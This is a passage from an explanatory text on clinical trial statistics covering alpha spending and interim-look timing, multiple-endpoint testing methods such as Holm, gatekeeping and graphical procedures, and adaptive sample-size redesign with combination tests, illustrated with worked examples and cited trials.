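| **Original plan** | | | | |
| 0.5 | 0.0015 | 2.963 | 0.0155 | 2.157 |
| 1 | 0.0250 | 1.969 | 0.0250 | 2.201 |
| **Revised timetable** | | | | |
| 0.4 | 0.0004 | 3.357 | 0.0131 | 2.224 |
| 0.7 | 0.0074 | 2.445 | 0.0197 | 2.305 |
| 1 | 0.0250 | 2.001 | 0.0250 | 2.309 |

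The overall false positive rate is 2.5% under both timetables. The change raises the final threshold by 0.03 with the O'Brien–Fleming type and by 0.11 with the Pocock type, so extra looks have less effect on it with a function that spends little alpha early on. A very early look can leave the later thresholds almost unchanged. When Proschan and colleagues add one at 20% of the information to the original plan, the other two thresholds stay at 2.963 and 1.969 with the O'Brien–Fleming type. With the Pocock type, the final threshold rises from 2.201 to 2.225.

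A trial of CP-316,311, an experimental antidepressant, needed this kind of adjustment. According to *A gentle introduction to group sequential design*, the sponsor planned an interim analysis at 67 of 134 patients, with a one-sided alpha of 0.1, but the analysis took place at 59 patients, or 44% of the information. The alpha available at that look fell from 0.02 to 0.013, which raised the z-score needed to stop for efficacy from 2.05 to 2.22. The observed one-sided p-value was 0.77, above the 0.59 threshold for stopping for futility.

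### What has to stay fixed

The investigators must choose the spending function before they see any results. Suppose they name the O'Brien–Fleming type in the protocol, find a Z of 2.3 halfway through, and decide that the Pocock type would have been more suitable. The Pocock threshold is 2.157, so they declare success. If Z had been below 2.157, they would have kept the original function and its final threshold of 1.969. This practice raises the false positive rate to about 3.4%, from the 2.5% that either function gives on its own.

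The planned maximum information must also stay the same, unless the reason for changing it is unrelated to the treatment effect. A sponsor who enlarges a trial because the interim effect looks small needs a different method, such as a combination test, which combines the results from each stage using a formula fixed in advance.

The third condition is that the observed effect must not influence when the looks happen. The threshold equation takes the information fractions as given and averages over all the results a useless drug could have produced. If the board looks sooner when the drug seems to be doing well, that average no longer applies to the trial.

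A board can still change its timetable because of holidays, slow enrolment or a late data transfer, but the lecture advises specifying the number and timing of looks in advance. DeMets and Lan suggest two early analyses before half the information is in, then two or three more at equal intervals.

### When the results decide the next look

Boards do break the third condition. If Z is just below the threshold, members will want to meet again soon, and few would think it ethical to wait six months for statistical reasons alone. How much the earlier look raises the false positive rate therefore matters in practice.

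In 1989, Lan and DeMets examined a fairly realistic case in which interim results affect the timing of later looks. Their trial had a one-sided alpha of 0.025 and four equally spaced looks planned. Whenever Z came within 20% of the threshold without crossing it, the board doubled the number of remaining looks. After a near miss at 50% of the information, for example, it would look at 62.5%, 75%, 87.5% and 100%. Proschan and colleagues report that the false positive rate and the power hardly changed with either an O'Brien–Fleming-type or a Pocock-type spending function.

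In 1992, Proschan, Follmann and Waclawiw tested how much investigators could raise the error rate by deliberately cheating on the timing of looks. In their three-look version, the investigators see the first result and then choose the time of the second look that maximizes their chance of rejecting the null hypothesis at either remaining look. Proschan and colleagues report that even this raised the error rate by no more than about 10%, which would take 2.5% to about 2.75%.

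DeMets and Lan describe the same work more pessimistically. They write that a determined abuser could double alpha, but that this does not happen with the commonly used spending functions. The two accounts seem compatible if the doubling requires an unusual function. If a function rises sharply at some point, investigators can use the results to decide whether to take the next look before or after the rise, but the common functions have no sharp rise.

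An immediate second look also gains less than a board might expect. Suppose a board using an O'Brien–Fleming-type spending function has looked at 20%, 40% and 60% of the information, and at the third look Z was 2.60 against a threshold of 2.68. If the board looks again at 61%, the function releases only another 0.0003 of alpha, and the new threshold is 2.73. If the drug has no effect, Z has about a 12% chance of crossing the threshold at 61%, compared with about 47% if the board instead waits until 80%, where the threshold is 2.29.

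These results suggest that a board should meet when patients' safety requires it, even if this makes the error rate slightly inaccurate. They apply only to changes in the timing of looks under a smooth spending function that the investigators chose in advance, not to switching functions or enlarging the trial.

### More or less information than planned

To calculate the information fraction, the statistician has to forecast the trial's total information. In a survival trial this means predicting the number of deaths by the end, and the forecast can be badly wrong.

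A wrong forecast doesn't invalidate the thresholds, because the correlation between the z statistics at two looks depends only on the ratio of the information at each. If 25 people had died by the first look and 60 by the second, the correlation is √(25/60), or 0.65, whether the trial ends with 100 deaths or 150. *Implementation of Group Sequential Logrank Tests in a Maximum Duration Trial* (Lan and Lachin, 1990) confirms that the method controls the false positive rate even when the estimated information fraction is biased. A wrong forecast does change how quickly the trial spends its alpha, and therefore its chance of stopping early.

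The investigators in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial revised their forecast of total events partway through. The trial tested whether drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats would prevent sudden death in heart attack survivors. The investigators had expected 425 sudden deaths and cardiac arrests. By April 1989 there had been 48, including 35 in one arm, and the expected total was down to 300. That put the information fraction at 0.16 instead of 0.11. The lecture gives a threshold of 2.97 for harm at that look and a Z of −3.22, which exceeds the threshold in magnitude. When the board unblinded the data, it found that the arm with 35 events was the one on active drugs. With the old forecast, the threshold would have been about 3.1, and the result would still have crossed it.

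#### Propranolol again

In the propranolol trial, the forecast of total deaths could have decided whether the result crossed the stopping boundary. The design figures that Friedman and colleagues report imply about 627 deaths by the end of the trial. The mortality rates at the sixth of seven looks, in October 1981, imply about 326 deaths by then, or 52% of the forecast. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary was calculated as if that look had 86% of the information. If the board had used an O'Brien–Fleming-type spending function with the original forecast, the threshold would have been about 2.9, and the trial's Z of 2.82 would not have reached it.

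By then, however, 627 was no longer a realistic total. After the first year, placebo patients were dying at a little over 3% a year, which points to around 400 deaths by June 1982. With that total, the information fraction would be about 0.8 and the threshold about 2.3. The result would have crossed that threshold comfortably, so the better forecast supports the decision to stop. A board in that position should revise the forecast from the overall death rate before anyone compares the two arms. Otherwise, it could choose a total that gives the threshold it wants.

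#### Spending by the calendar

If the forecast number of deaths is too low, the trial can run out of alpha before it ends. If 100 deaths are expected but 150 occur, a look at the hundredth death would spend all the remaining alpha with a third of the data still to come. To prevent this, the statistician can spend alpha according to the fraction of the trial's scheduled duration that has passed, while still using the number of deaths at each look to calculate the correlations between the test statistics.

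Proschan and colleagues work through a six-year trial that spends alpha by calendar time, using the O'Brien–Fleming-type function. After one year there have been 25 deaths, and the threshold is 5.36. After two years there have been 60 deaths. A third of the time has passed, so the trial may have spent a total of 0.0001, and the threshold is 3.72. The earlier looks use so little alpha that the final threshold is 1.96 to two decimal places. An advantage of this method is that everyone knows the end date, but elapsed time may be a poor measure of how much evidence has accumulated, especially if enrolment is slow and much of the follow-up comes late.

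#### The final analysis

At the last analysis, the trial spends whatever alpha is left, whether it has collected more or less information than planned. The spending function stays at α for any information fraction above 1. If the trial has collected less than planned, the statistician treats the last analysis as t = 1 but uses the actual amount of information to compute the correlations between the test statistics.

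Suppose a trial is planned for 400 patients, with a look at 200. With O'Brien–Fleming-type spending, the final threshold is 1.969 as planned, 1.971 if the trial ends with 480 patients, and 1.965 if it ends with 320. With Pocock-type spending, the thresholds are 2.20, 2.23 and 2.15. All six thresholds keep the false positive rate at 2.5%, provided the trial's size changed for a reason unrelated to the results, such as fast enrolment or a lack of money. If the sponsor stopped at 320 because the results looked good, the last analysis was in effect an unplanned interim look.

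A trial can also collect more data because its board decides to continue after the boundary is crossed. Suppose Z crosses the Pocock-type threshold of 2.157 halfway through, but the board continues the trial to collect more safety data. In theory, the investigators can already reject the null hypothesis, whatever the later results are. DeMets and Lan note that clinicians, and even statisticians, may be uncomfortable claiming success if those results are weaker.

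Alternatively, a trial that crossed the threshold at the halfway look can give up its claim to early success and take back the alpha it spent, which lowers the final threshold from 2.201 to 1.96. This is safe because a trial of a useless drug had only a 0.0155 chance of crossing halfway, and any false positives after the board's decision must come from that group. Trials that didn't cross still face the 2.201 threshold and add at most 0.0095, so the total false positive rate is at most 0.025.

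## Testing several endpoints in order

Alpha spending controls the false positive rate for one endpoint over several looks. Most trials measure several endpoints, and the correction they need depends on what the sponsor wants to claim. If success on any one endpoint is enough, the sponsor has to divide alpha among them. If the drug must succeed on all of them, the sponsor can test each at full alpha but will miss more drugs that work. A sponsor that ranks its endpoints in advance can also test them in that order, each at full alpha, as long as it stops at the first failure. This method needs extra care when the trial has interim looks.

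### Success on any endpoint

*Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), FDA's final guidance, describes a company testing a burn treatment without knowing whether it will speed up wound closure or reduce scarring. Either effect would be valuable, so the company makes both primary endpoints, the ones that decide whether the trial has met its objective. If the two endpoints are unrelated, testing each at a one-sided 2.5% level would nearly double the false positive rate.

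A Bonferroni correction gives each of the two endpoints a threshold of 0.0125, which keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 2.5% however the endpoints are correlated. The company could also split the 2.5% unequally, with 0.020 for wound closure and 0.005 for scarring, provided that it decides this before seeing the data.

Sture Holm's 1979 procedure improves on Bonferroni while keeping the same limit on false positives. It compares the smallest p-value with α/m, where m is the number of endpoints, the next smallest with α/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. If α is 0.025 and the one-sided p-values are 0.010 for wound closure and 0.020 for scarring, Bonferroni establishes only the first effect, because it compares both p-values with 0.0125. Holm establishes both, because after the first success it compares the second p-value with 0.025.

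The larger threshold still keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 2.5%. If the treatment affects neither endpoint, a false positive requires the smaller p-value to be below 0.0125, and the Bonferroni correction limits the chance of that to 2.5%. If the treatment affects one endpoint, only the other can produce a false positive, and its threshold is never above 0.025.

Hochberg's procedure uses the same thresholds as Holm's but starts from the largest p-value, which gives it more power. With p-values of 0.020 and 0.024, Holm's procedure stops immediately because 0.020 exceeds 0.0125, while under Hochberg's both effects are significant because the larger p-value is below 0.025. According to the FDA, Hochberg's procedure controls the error rate when the tests are independent and usually when they are positively correlated, but not for some negatively correlated tests.

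A sponsor can also avoid the correction by merging the endpoints into one. Heart trials often count the first heart attack, stroke or death as a single event, which requires only one test. The merged result can mislead if the drug mainly prevents the least serious event. In RENAAL, a trial of losartan in people with diabetic kidney disease, 52% of the first events were doublings of serum creatinine (a blood marker of kidney function), 19% were end-stage kidney disease and 29% were deaths. A benefit on the merged endpoint could therefore come largely from the laboratory measure, so the FDA wants sponsors to report each component separately. Ristl (2019), in *Methods for the analysis of multiple endpoints in small populations*, points out that combining results across endpoints can also increase power, which matters most in small trials.

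### Success on every endpoint

For some diseases, a drug must improve more than one symptom to be considered effective. A migraine trial, for example, can require both that more patients are free of pain two hours after the dose and that more are free of their most bothersome other symptom, such as nausea or sensitivity to light. Endpoints that must all succeed are called co-primary. Trials of combination vaccines also use them, with one endpoint for each pathogen.

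Co-primary endpoints need no correction, which statisticians prove with the intersection-union argument. The claim that the drug works on both endpoints is false if at least one null hypothesis is true. Call that hypothesis H1. To make the false claim, the sponsor has to reject H1 and H2 together, and

P(reject H1 and H2) ≤ P(reject H1) ≤ α

The same reasoning holds if only H2 is true or if both hypotheses are, and it extends to any number of endpoints. The endpoints don't need to be independent.

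If the drug does nothing and the endpoints are independent, the chance of a false claim is only 0.025², or about 0.06%. Because this chance is so low, sponsors have suggested relaxing each test, for instance to a two-sided level of 0.07. FDA rejects the idea, and the inequality shows why. A drug might relieve pain so well that the pain test is certain to succeed, but have no effect on nausea. The sponsor would then claim success on both endpoints whenever the nausea test gave a false positive, which would happen 3.5% of the time at the relaxed level.

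The argument applies only to the joint claim. A company whose drug relieves pain but fails on nausea can't claim the pain result afterwards, because success on either endpoint would then count.

Requiring a trial to succeed on every endpoint reduces its power. If a trial has 80% power for each of two independent endpoints, it has only 64% power for both. Raising the power for each endpoint to 90% raises the joint power to 81%, but takes about a third more participants. With four independent endpoints at 80% each, the joint power is 41%. The loss is smaller when the endpoints are positively correlated. The FDA advises sponsors to think carefully before using more than two co-primary endpoints.

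### Success in a ranked order

Many sponsors have one endpoint that matters most for approval and others they would like to mention on the drug's label. Under fixed-sequence testing, they set the order of the endpoints in advance, test each in turn at full alpha, and stop at the first that fails.

This works because the sponsor can't make a false claim before reaching the first endpoint on the list that the drug doesn't affect. The chance of rejecting that endpoint's null hypothesis is at most 2.5%, and the sponsor can't make claims about any later endpoint without rejecting it.

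If the sponsor chooses the wrong order, a strong result can be lost. In FDA's example, the p-values are 0.59 for the first endpoint and 0.001 for the second. The second result doesn't count because the first endpoint failed, although it would have easily passed a Bonferroni correction. If the sponsor could ignore the first endpoint after seeing it fail, it would again have two chances of success.

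Sometimes the hypotheses have a natural order. A sponsor may want to show first that a new drug is no worse than an existing one by more than a set margin (non-inferiority), and then that it is better (superiority). On a single endpoint, both tests can use full alpha. But after showing non-inferiority on the first endpoint, the sponsor may want to test both superiority on that endpoint and non-inferiority on another. Either test could then give a false positive, so the sponsor has to split alpha between them or put them in order.

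#### Closed testing

Holm's procedure and fixed-sequence testing are cases of closed testing, a general method that Marcus, Peritz and Gabriel published in 1976. The statistician chooses a level-α test for every combination of the null hypotheses, which tests the joint hypothesis that all those in the combination are true. The sponsor may reject an individual hypothesis only if the tests reject every combination that contains it.

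Suppose the drug affects endpoint 2 but not endpoints 1 and 3. To make any false claim, the sponsor has to reject the joint hypothesis that the drug has no effect on either endpoint 1 or endpoint 3. That hypothesis is true, so its test rejects it at most 2.5% of the time. The same argument applies to any set of true null hypotheses, so the family-wise error rate never exceeds α, whichever endpoints the drug affects. Statisticians call this strong control, while a method with only weak control guarantees that limit only when the drug affects none of the endpoints.

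With two endpoints, the only combination to test besides the individual hypotheses is that both nulls are true. Testing this combination with a Bonferroni correction gives Holm's procedure, while testing it using only the first endpoint, at full alpha, gives the fixed sequence.

Listing every combination becomes laborious as endpoints are added, since four hypotheses already have 15 combinations, counting each hypothesis on its own. Step-by-step procedures avoid this listing. *The sequential rejection principle of familywise error control* (2012) shows that each step needs to control the error rate only when all earlier rejections were correct. If an earlier rejection was wrong, the family already contains a false positive, and another one doesn't raise the family-wise error rate. The method must also satisfy a monotonicity condition. In practice, this means that rejecting one hypothesis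 never makes it harder to reject the others.

#### Serial and parallel gatekeeping

Gatekeeping applies the same idea to groups of endpoints. The sponsor puts the primary endpoints in one group and the secondary endpoints in another. In serial gatekeeping, which suits trials with co-primary endpoints, the sponsor can test the secondary endpoints only if every primary endpoint succeeds. The secondary group then gets the full alpha, which the sponsor can divide among those endpoints using Holm's procedure or another valid method.

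With parallel gatekeeping, one success in the primary group is enough to continue, but only the alpha from the successful tests carries over. Suppose the burns trial assigns 0.0125 to each primary endpoint and uses quality of life as the secondary endpoint. If only wound closure succeeds, the company can test quality of life at 0.0125. If scarring succeeds as well, it can test quality of life at 0.025.

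This gives the company a reason to use Bonferroni for its primary endpoints instead of the more powerful Holm procedure. Under Holm, the alpha from wound closure would go to scarring, and none would reach quality of life unless both primary endpoints succeeded. A sponsor should probably choose Holm if it needs both primary results and Bonferroni if it cares more about the secondary endpoint.

### Drawing the plan as a graph

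When a trial has several doses as well as several endpoints, a written description of the testing order becomes hard to check. In 2009, Frank Bretz and colleagues proposed drawing the order as a graph. Each hypothesis is a point with an initial share of alpha, and the shares add up to no more than the total. If the sponsor rejects a hypothesis, its alpha moves along arrows to other hypotheses. The weight on each arrow is the fraction of that alpha that moves along it, and the weights leaving any point add up to at most 1.

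The sponsor can start with any hypothesis whose p-value is no greater than its share of alpha. After rejecting hypothesis j, the sponsor removes it from the graph and updates the share of every remaining hypothesis k:

new αₖ = αₖ + αⱼ × wⱼₖ

where wⱼₖ is the weight on the arrow from j to k. The arrows that led into j must now lead to wherever j's own arrows went. For any two remaining hypotheses l and k, the new weight is

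new wₗₖ = (wₗₖ + wₗⱼ × wⱼₖ) / (1 − wₗⱼ × wⱼₗ)

The denominator accounts for alpha that would otherwise go from l to j and straight back. If the denominator is zero, the new weight is zero. The sponsor repeats these steps until no remaining p-value is small enough to reject its hypothesis. The order in which it rejects eligible hypotheses doesn't affect the final result.

*Sequentially rejective graphical multiple comparison procedures based on Bonferroni tests*, a guide to software for these graphs, describes a trial that compares two doses with a control on a primary and a secondary endpoint. H1 and H3 are the primary and secondary hypotheses for the low dose, and H2 and H4 are those for the high dose. Suppose the sponsor gives H1 and H2 an alpha of 0.0125 each and draws arrows with a weight of 1 from H1 to H3, H3 to H2, H2 to H4, and H4 back to H1. Suppose the trial then produces one-sided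 p-values of 0.010, 0.020, 0.008 and 0.030 for H1 to H4. The table shows the alpha available at each step.

| Step | H1 (p = 0.010) | H2 (p = 0.020) | H3 (p = 0.008) | H4 (p = 0.030) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 0 | 0 | Reject H1 |
| 2 | rejected | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 0 | Reject H3 |
| 3 | rejected | 0.0250 | rejected | 0 | Reject H2 |
| 4 | rejected | rejected | rejected | 0.0250 | Do not reject H4 |

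At the start, H2 is not significant, since its p-value of 0.020 is greater than 0.0125. It succeeds at the third step because the alpha from the low dose has passed to it through H3. The trial establishes both effects of the low dose and the primary effect of the high dose. An equal Bonferroni correction across the four hypotheses would have set a threshold of 0.00625 and rejected none of them. Holm would also have rejected none, because its first threshold is the same.

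A sponsor should check the consequences of the arrows before the trial. If the p-value for H3 had been 0.020, the sponsor would have rejected only H1. The alpha would have stayed with H3, and the high dose would have failed on its primary endpoint even though the data for that endpoint were the same. A sponsor that considers the high dose's primary result more important than the low dose's secondary result could draw an arrow directly from H1 to H2. With the original p-values, the sponsor would then reject H2 at the second step.

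Fixed-sequence testing can be drawn as a graph in which the first hypothesis starts with all the alpha and each arrow points to the next hypothesis in the list. In the graph of Holm's procedure for two endpoints, each endpoint starts with half the alpha and has an arrow to the other. FDA's guidance includes both graphs and recommends comparing plans by working through hypothetical results.

### Secondary endpoints in a trial with interim looks

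In a trial with one analysis, a sponsor can test the primary endpoint at 2.5% and, if it succeeds, the secondary endpoint at 2.5%. A group sequential trial might follow the same approach by using an O'Brien–Fleming boundary for the primary endpoint and, whenever that endpoint crosses it, testing the secondary endpoint at the usual threshold of 1.96. Hung, Wang and O'Neill (2007) warned in *Statistical considerations for testing multiple endpoints* that this may not control the overall error rate. The fixed-sequence argument assumes that the secondary test has a 2.5% false positive rate, but a test that could take place at either of two looks can have a higher one.

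Suppose a trial has one interim look, halfway through, and tests its primary endpoint against O'Brien–Fleming-type thresholds of 2.963 at that look and 1.969 at the end. The drug has no effect on the secondary endpoint and a modest effect on the primary one, whose expected Z is 1.00 at the halfway look and 1.42 at the end. In the worst case, the two endpoints are perfectly correlated, so the primary Z always exceeds the secondary Z by 1.00 at the halfway look and by 1.42 at the end.

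At the halfway look, the primary endpoint crosses 2.963 exactly when the secondary Z is above 1.96, so the trial stops there whenever the secondary endpoint happens to look significant. If the trial continues, the primary endpoint crosses 1.969 at the end whenever the secondary Z is above 0.55, so every secondary Z above 1.96 also counts as a success then. The secondary endpoint therefore gives a false positive if its Z exceeds 1.96 at either look. This is the same as testing it twice without correction, and the false positive rate is about 4.2%.

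The rate can't go higher in this design, because a false claim requires the secondary Z to exceed 1.96 at one of the two looks. Glimm, Maurer and Bretz (2009), in *Hierarchical testing of multiple endpoints in group‐sequential trials*, derived a sharp upper bound of this kind, meaning one that a trial can reach.

Real endpoints are less closely related than in the worst case, so the increase in false positives is often smaller. If the correlation is 0.5 and the drug's effect on the primary endpoint gives the trial 90% power in a single analysis, the secondary false positive rate is about 2.9%. If the endpoints are uncorrelated and the trial stops as soon as the primary endpoint succeeds, the rate does not increase, because the timing of the secondary test does not depend on the secondary data. But sponsors rarely know the correlation well enough to rely on it. Even with uncorrelated endpoints,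 the rate can reach 4.2% if the sponsor continues the trial after the primary endpoint succeeds and tests the secondary endpoint again at a critical value of 1.96.

#### A separate boundary for the secondary endpoint

The standard remedy is to give the secondary endpoint its own stopping boundary, also at a one-sided level of 2.5%. The sponsor still tests it only after the primary endpoint has succeeded. If the drug has no effect on the primary endpoint, any false claim requires a false positive there first, which has at most a 2.5% chance. If the drug does affect the primary endpoint, only the secondary result can be false, and the secondary boundary limits the chance of a false positive to 2.5% across all looks.

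The primary and secondary endpoints can use boundaries of different shapes. *Testing a Primary and a Secondary Endpoint in a Group Sequential Design* (Tamhane, Mehta and Liu, 2010) compared every combination of O'Brien–Fleming and Pocock boundaries in two-look trials. It found that using O'Brien–Fleming for the primary endpoint and Pocock for the secondary generally gave the best power for both.

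Pocock's boundary can work well for a secondary endpoint, even though sponsors usually avoid it, because the secondary endpoint may get only one test. Suppose the primary endpoint crosses its boundary at the halfway look, the trial stops, and the secondary Z is 2.40. With the Pocock-type spending function from the previous section, the threshold is 2.157 and the secondary endpoint succeeds. With the O'Brien–Fleming type, the threshold is 2.963 and the endpoint fails with most of its alpha unused. If the trial continues to the end, however, the secondary threshold is higher with the Pocock type, at 2.201 compared with 1.969 for the O'Brien–Fleming type.

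Tamhane and colleagues also found that the family-wise error rate is highest when the correlation between the endpoints is 1, and they calculated thresholds for lower correlations. A sponsor sure of a lower correlation could use a slightly more lenient secondary boundary. Tamhane, Gou and colleagues later extended the results to more than two looks in *A gatekeeping procedure to test a primary and a secondary endpoint*.

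A sponsor that will continue the trial to its planned end, whatever the primary result, can use a simpler method: test the secondary endpoint once, at the final analysis, with a threshold of 1.96. The early result can't affect when that test takes place, so the false positive rate stays at 2.5%.

#### Endpoints that gather information at different speeds

In cancer trials, the primary endpoint is often the time until the disease gets worse or the patient dies, and the secondary endpoint is overall survival. FDA explains that an effect on progression can appear sooner and is often larger, because treatments given after the disease progresses can mask an effect on survival. Deaths also accumulate more slowly. The trial might cross its primary boundary when 70% of the planned progression events have occurred but only 40% of the planned deaths.

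The secondary boundary should then use the information fraction for deaths. With an O'Brien–Fleming-type spending function, the survival threshold at an information fraction of 40% is 3.357, which few drugs would reach. If the sponsor wants a firm conclusion about survival, the trial may have to keep following patients after it succeeds on the primary endpoint. *Hierarchical Testing of a Primary and a Secondary Endpoint* examines trials in which the information fractions for the two endpoints differ in this way.

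When a group sequential trial tests several survival endpoints, the standard formula for the correlation between looks doesn't hold for the secondary log-rank tests (the usual comparison of survival times), as Thomsen, Lausvig and colleagues (2024) show in *Familywise error for multiple time‐to‐event endpoints in a group sequential design*. Ordinary group sequential software uses that formula to set thresholds, so a sponsor with correlated survival endpoints should check the trial's error rate by simulation.

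Graphical testing procedures can be combined with interim looks. Each hypothesis gets its own spending function, and when it receives more alpha, the statistician recalculates its thresholds using the larger total. For example, a hypothesis with an alpha of 0.0125 and an O'Brien–Fleming-type spending function has a z-score threshold of 3.34 at the halfway look. If success on another hypothesis raises its alpha to 0.025, that threshold falls to 2.963.

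### How much adjustment regulators expect

In its guidance on multiple endpoints, FDA expects sponsors to control the error rate across the primary and secondary endpoints together. Sponsors should name all of these endpoints, and the analyses they will use, before the trial begins. A secondary result can support a claim only if the trial has first succeeded on its primary endpoints. The guidance isn't binding, and FDA doesn't favor a particular method but advises sponsors to choose the most powerful one that suits the trial and controls the error rate. The guidance has no section on interim looks, so sponsors have to combine it with the methods above.

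Exploratory endpoints, which sponsors use to generate ideas for later research, need no adjustment. FDA also allows descriptive results on the label, such as how quickly an established benefit appears, if the label doesn't present them as statistically rigorous conclusions. It advises sponsors to limit the number of secondary endpoints, because adding one either leaves less alpha for the others or lengthens a sequence that the sponsor may have to stop testing before the end.

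The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman rejected routine adjustment in *No Adjustments Are Needed for Multiple Comparisons* (1990). He argued that it treats chance as the default explanation for all of a study's findings, as if all the null hypotheses might be true at once, which few scientists believe about the things they choose to study. Adjustment also hides real effects, and he thought researchers should be willing to follow leads that may turn out to be wrong, since later work can correct them.

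Correcting for multiple tests can greatly increase the chance of missing real effects. Suppose a study has 90% power for each of ten endpoints at a one-sided 2.5% level. A Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.0025 and the power for each endpoint to about 67%, so the chance of missing a real effect on any one endpoint rises from 10% to about 33%. There is also no obvious rule for deciding which tests belong to the same family. Nobody asks two companies testing one drug each in separate trials to share one alpha. FDA acknowledges that a single trial of several drugs for the same disease may need to be handled differently from a trial with several endpoints.

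Rothman's point about chance applies less to the methods in this section, because they don't assume that every null hypothesis is true. Strong control limits the error rate no matter which effects are real, and Holm's procedure and the graphs relax the thresholds for the remaining hypotheses as others are rejected.

His argument also depends on someone following up the result. An epidemiologist who reports ten associations expects others to check them. After a confirmatory trial, a regulator may approve the drug and doctors may prescribe it for years without another trial of the same question. The sponsor also chooses the endpoints and profits from a positive result. If it could claim success on any of ten independent endpoints, each tested at a one-sided 2.5% level, a useless drug would have about a 22% chance of being declared a success. *Multiple Testing Problems in Pharmaceutical Statistics*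 (2010) adds that sponsors have a practical reason to care, because a trial can fail if its planners disregard these issues.

The case for adjustment is therefore strong when a trial has several routes to an approval or a label claim, and Rothman's objection is more convincing for exploratory analyses. FDA's rules already make roughly the same distinction, though it can be hard to apply to a particular trial. The economists Niehaus, Viviano and Wüthrich (2022), in *Comment on "Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials"*, welcomed the guidance for bringing clarity to an area of statistical practice they called "quite confused (and confusing!)".

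## Changing the design during the trial

Alpha spending lets a board change when it analyzes the interim data, and gatekeeping lets a sponsor test several endpoints, but both methods assume that the trial's size, endpoints and patient population stay as planned. Interim results often give a sponsor reasons to change them. *Interim analysis incorporating short‐ and long‐term binary endpoints* notes that once a trial has an interim analysis "it will be tempting to redesign" it. The sponsor may want to enroll more patients if the effect looks smaller than expected, or to continue enrolling only one group if the effect appears only there.

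If the sponsor can choose the second stage based on the results of the first, the ordinary final test, which pools all the data, has too high a false positive rate.

### The worst case for a new sample size

Suppose the first stage has n₁ patients and a z statistic of Z₁, and the second has n₂ patients and a z statistic, from those patients alone, of Z′. The pooled statistic is

Z = (√n₁ Z₁ + √n₂ Z′) / √(n₁ + n₂)

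If the drug has no effect and n₂ was fixed in advance, Z exceeds the threshold c with probability α. If the sponsor picks n₂ after seeing Z₁, it can pick the value that gives Z the best chance of exceeding c. Michael Proschan and Sally Hunsberger worked out that choice in 1995. When Z₁ is between 0 and c, the most favourable second stage has

n₂ = n₁ (c²/Z₁² − 1)

patients, and Z′ then has to exceed only √(c² − Z₁²). A trial that has just missed the threshold does best with a few more patients, since a little luck will carry it over. A trial with a poor start does best with many more, which dilute the early results. The table gives the chance that a useless drug will succeed when c is 1.96 and the sponsor had planned two stages of equal size.

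| Z₁ | Chance with the planned second stage | Most favourable second stage, as a multiple of the first | Chance with that second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | under 0.01% | as large as possible | close to 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.2% | 14.4 | 2.9% |
| 1.0 | 3.8% | 2.8 | 4.6% |
| 1.5 | 10.2% | 0.7 | 10.4% |
| 1.8 | 16.6% | 0.2 | 21.9% |
| 2.1 | 25.1% | none (stop and claim success) | 100% |

We can find the overall rate by plotting Z₁ on the horizontal axis and Z′ on the vertical. For a useless drug, the point follows a circular normal distribution around the origin. With any fixed n₂, the pooled test rejects when the point lies beyond a straight line at distance c from the origin. As n₂ rises from zero to infinity, that line turns through 90 degrees around a circle of radius c. A sponsor who always makes the most favourable choice of n₂ succeeds whenever the point lies beyond at least one of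 these lines.

The region beyond the lines has three parts. At each end is half of the area beyond a single line, which has probability α/2. Between them is a quarter of the plane outside the circle. The point falls outside the whole circle with probability exp(−c²/2), so the worst-case false positive rate is

α + exp(−c²/2)/4

This raises a one-sided type I error rate of 2.5% to 6.2%, and one of 5% to 11.5%. Of the 6.2%, 2.5 percentage points come from trials that stop when Z₁ exceeds 1.96, 2.4 points from trials with Z₁ between 0 and 1.96, and the remaining 1.25 points from trials with a negative Z₁ and a practically infinite second stage.

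No sponsor could pay for an infinite second stage, so the realistic worst-case error rate is lower. When the protocol limits the size of the second stage, the line turns through a smaller angle, and the same geometry gives the rate. If the second stage must be at least as large as the first and at most three times as large, the line turns only 15 degrees, and the worst case is 3.1%. If the sponsor may also shorten or skip the second stage, the worst case is 4.9%. Most of the increase in error from resizing within ordinary limits therefore comes from the freedom to stop early without a proper boundary.

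Other changes can inflate the type 1 error rate more. Graf, Bauer and colleagues (2014), in *Maximum type 1 error rate inflation in multiarmed clinical trials*, report that the worst-case rate rises from 6.2% to 10.6% if the sponsor can resize each arm separately. If the treated patients have done well by chance so far, the sponsor adds few of them and many controls. To do this, the sponsor must know roughly what the average outcome would be if the treatment had no effect, which it might learn from earlier trials of the same control treatment.

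Graf and colleagues also examined a trial that starts with two doses and keeps the one that looks better. If both arms are resized equally and no correction is applied, the worst-case false positive rate is 8.9%. A Dunnett correction, which raises the threshold to allow for comparing several treatments with one control group, lowers it to 5.2%. This is still about twice the intended rate because the correction accounts for the number of doses but not the new sample size.

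### Combining p-values from separate stages

Pooling fails because the sponsor's choice of n₂ determines how much weight each stage gets in the final statistic. Peter Bauer and K. Köhne solved this in 1994 by calculating a separate p-value for each stage and combining the two with a formula fixed in advance. They used a product that the statistician R. A. Fisher had proposed for combining independent experiments. With a one-sided α of 0.025, the trial succeeds if

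p₁ × p′ ≤ 0.0038

where p₁ comes from the first stage and p′ from the patients enrolled afterwards. If the drug does nothing, p′ is below 0.05 in 5% of trials, below 0.10 in 10%, and so on, whether the second stage has 50 patients or 5,000. The sponsor's choice of second stage can't change that, provided that it chooses before seeing any second-stage results. The product of two such p-values is 0.0038 or less in 2.5% of trials.

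If the first-stage p-value is 0.08, for example, the second-stage p-value must be 0.0475 or less. The sponsor can then choose a second-stage sample size that gives a good chance of reaching that value if the drug works. If p₁ is already below 0.0038, the product will be below the threshold whatever the second-stage result, so the trial can stop.

Fisher's product differs from the ordinary test even when nothing changes, which makes sponsors pay for flexibility they may never use. The weighted inverse-normal test avoids this. Cui, Hung and Wang proposed it in 1999 for group sequential trials that might need more patients, and Lehmacher and Wassmer published a general version the same year. Each stage's p-value is converted back into a z statistic, and the test uses

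Z = w₁Z₁ + w₂Z′, where w₁² + w₂² = 1

The sponsor sets the weights from the planned stage sizes and keeps them fixed, even if the second stage grows. For two equal planned stages, both weights are √0.5. If the trial runs as planned, the weighted statistic equals the ordinary pooled statistic.

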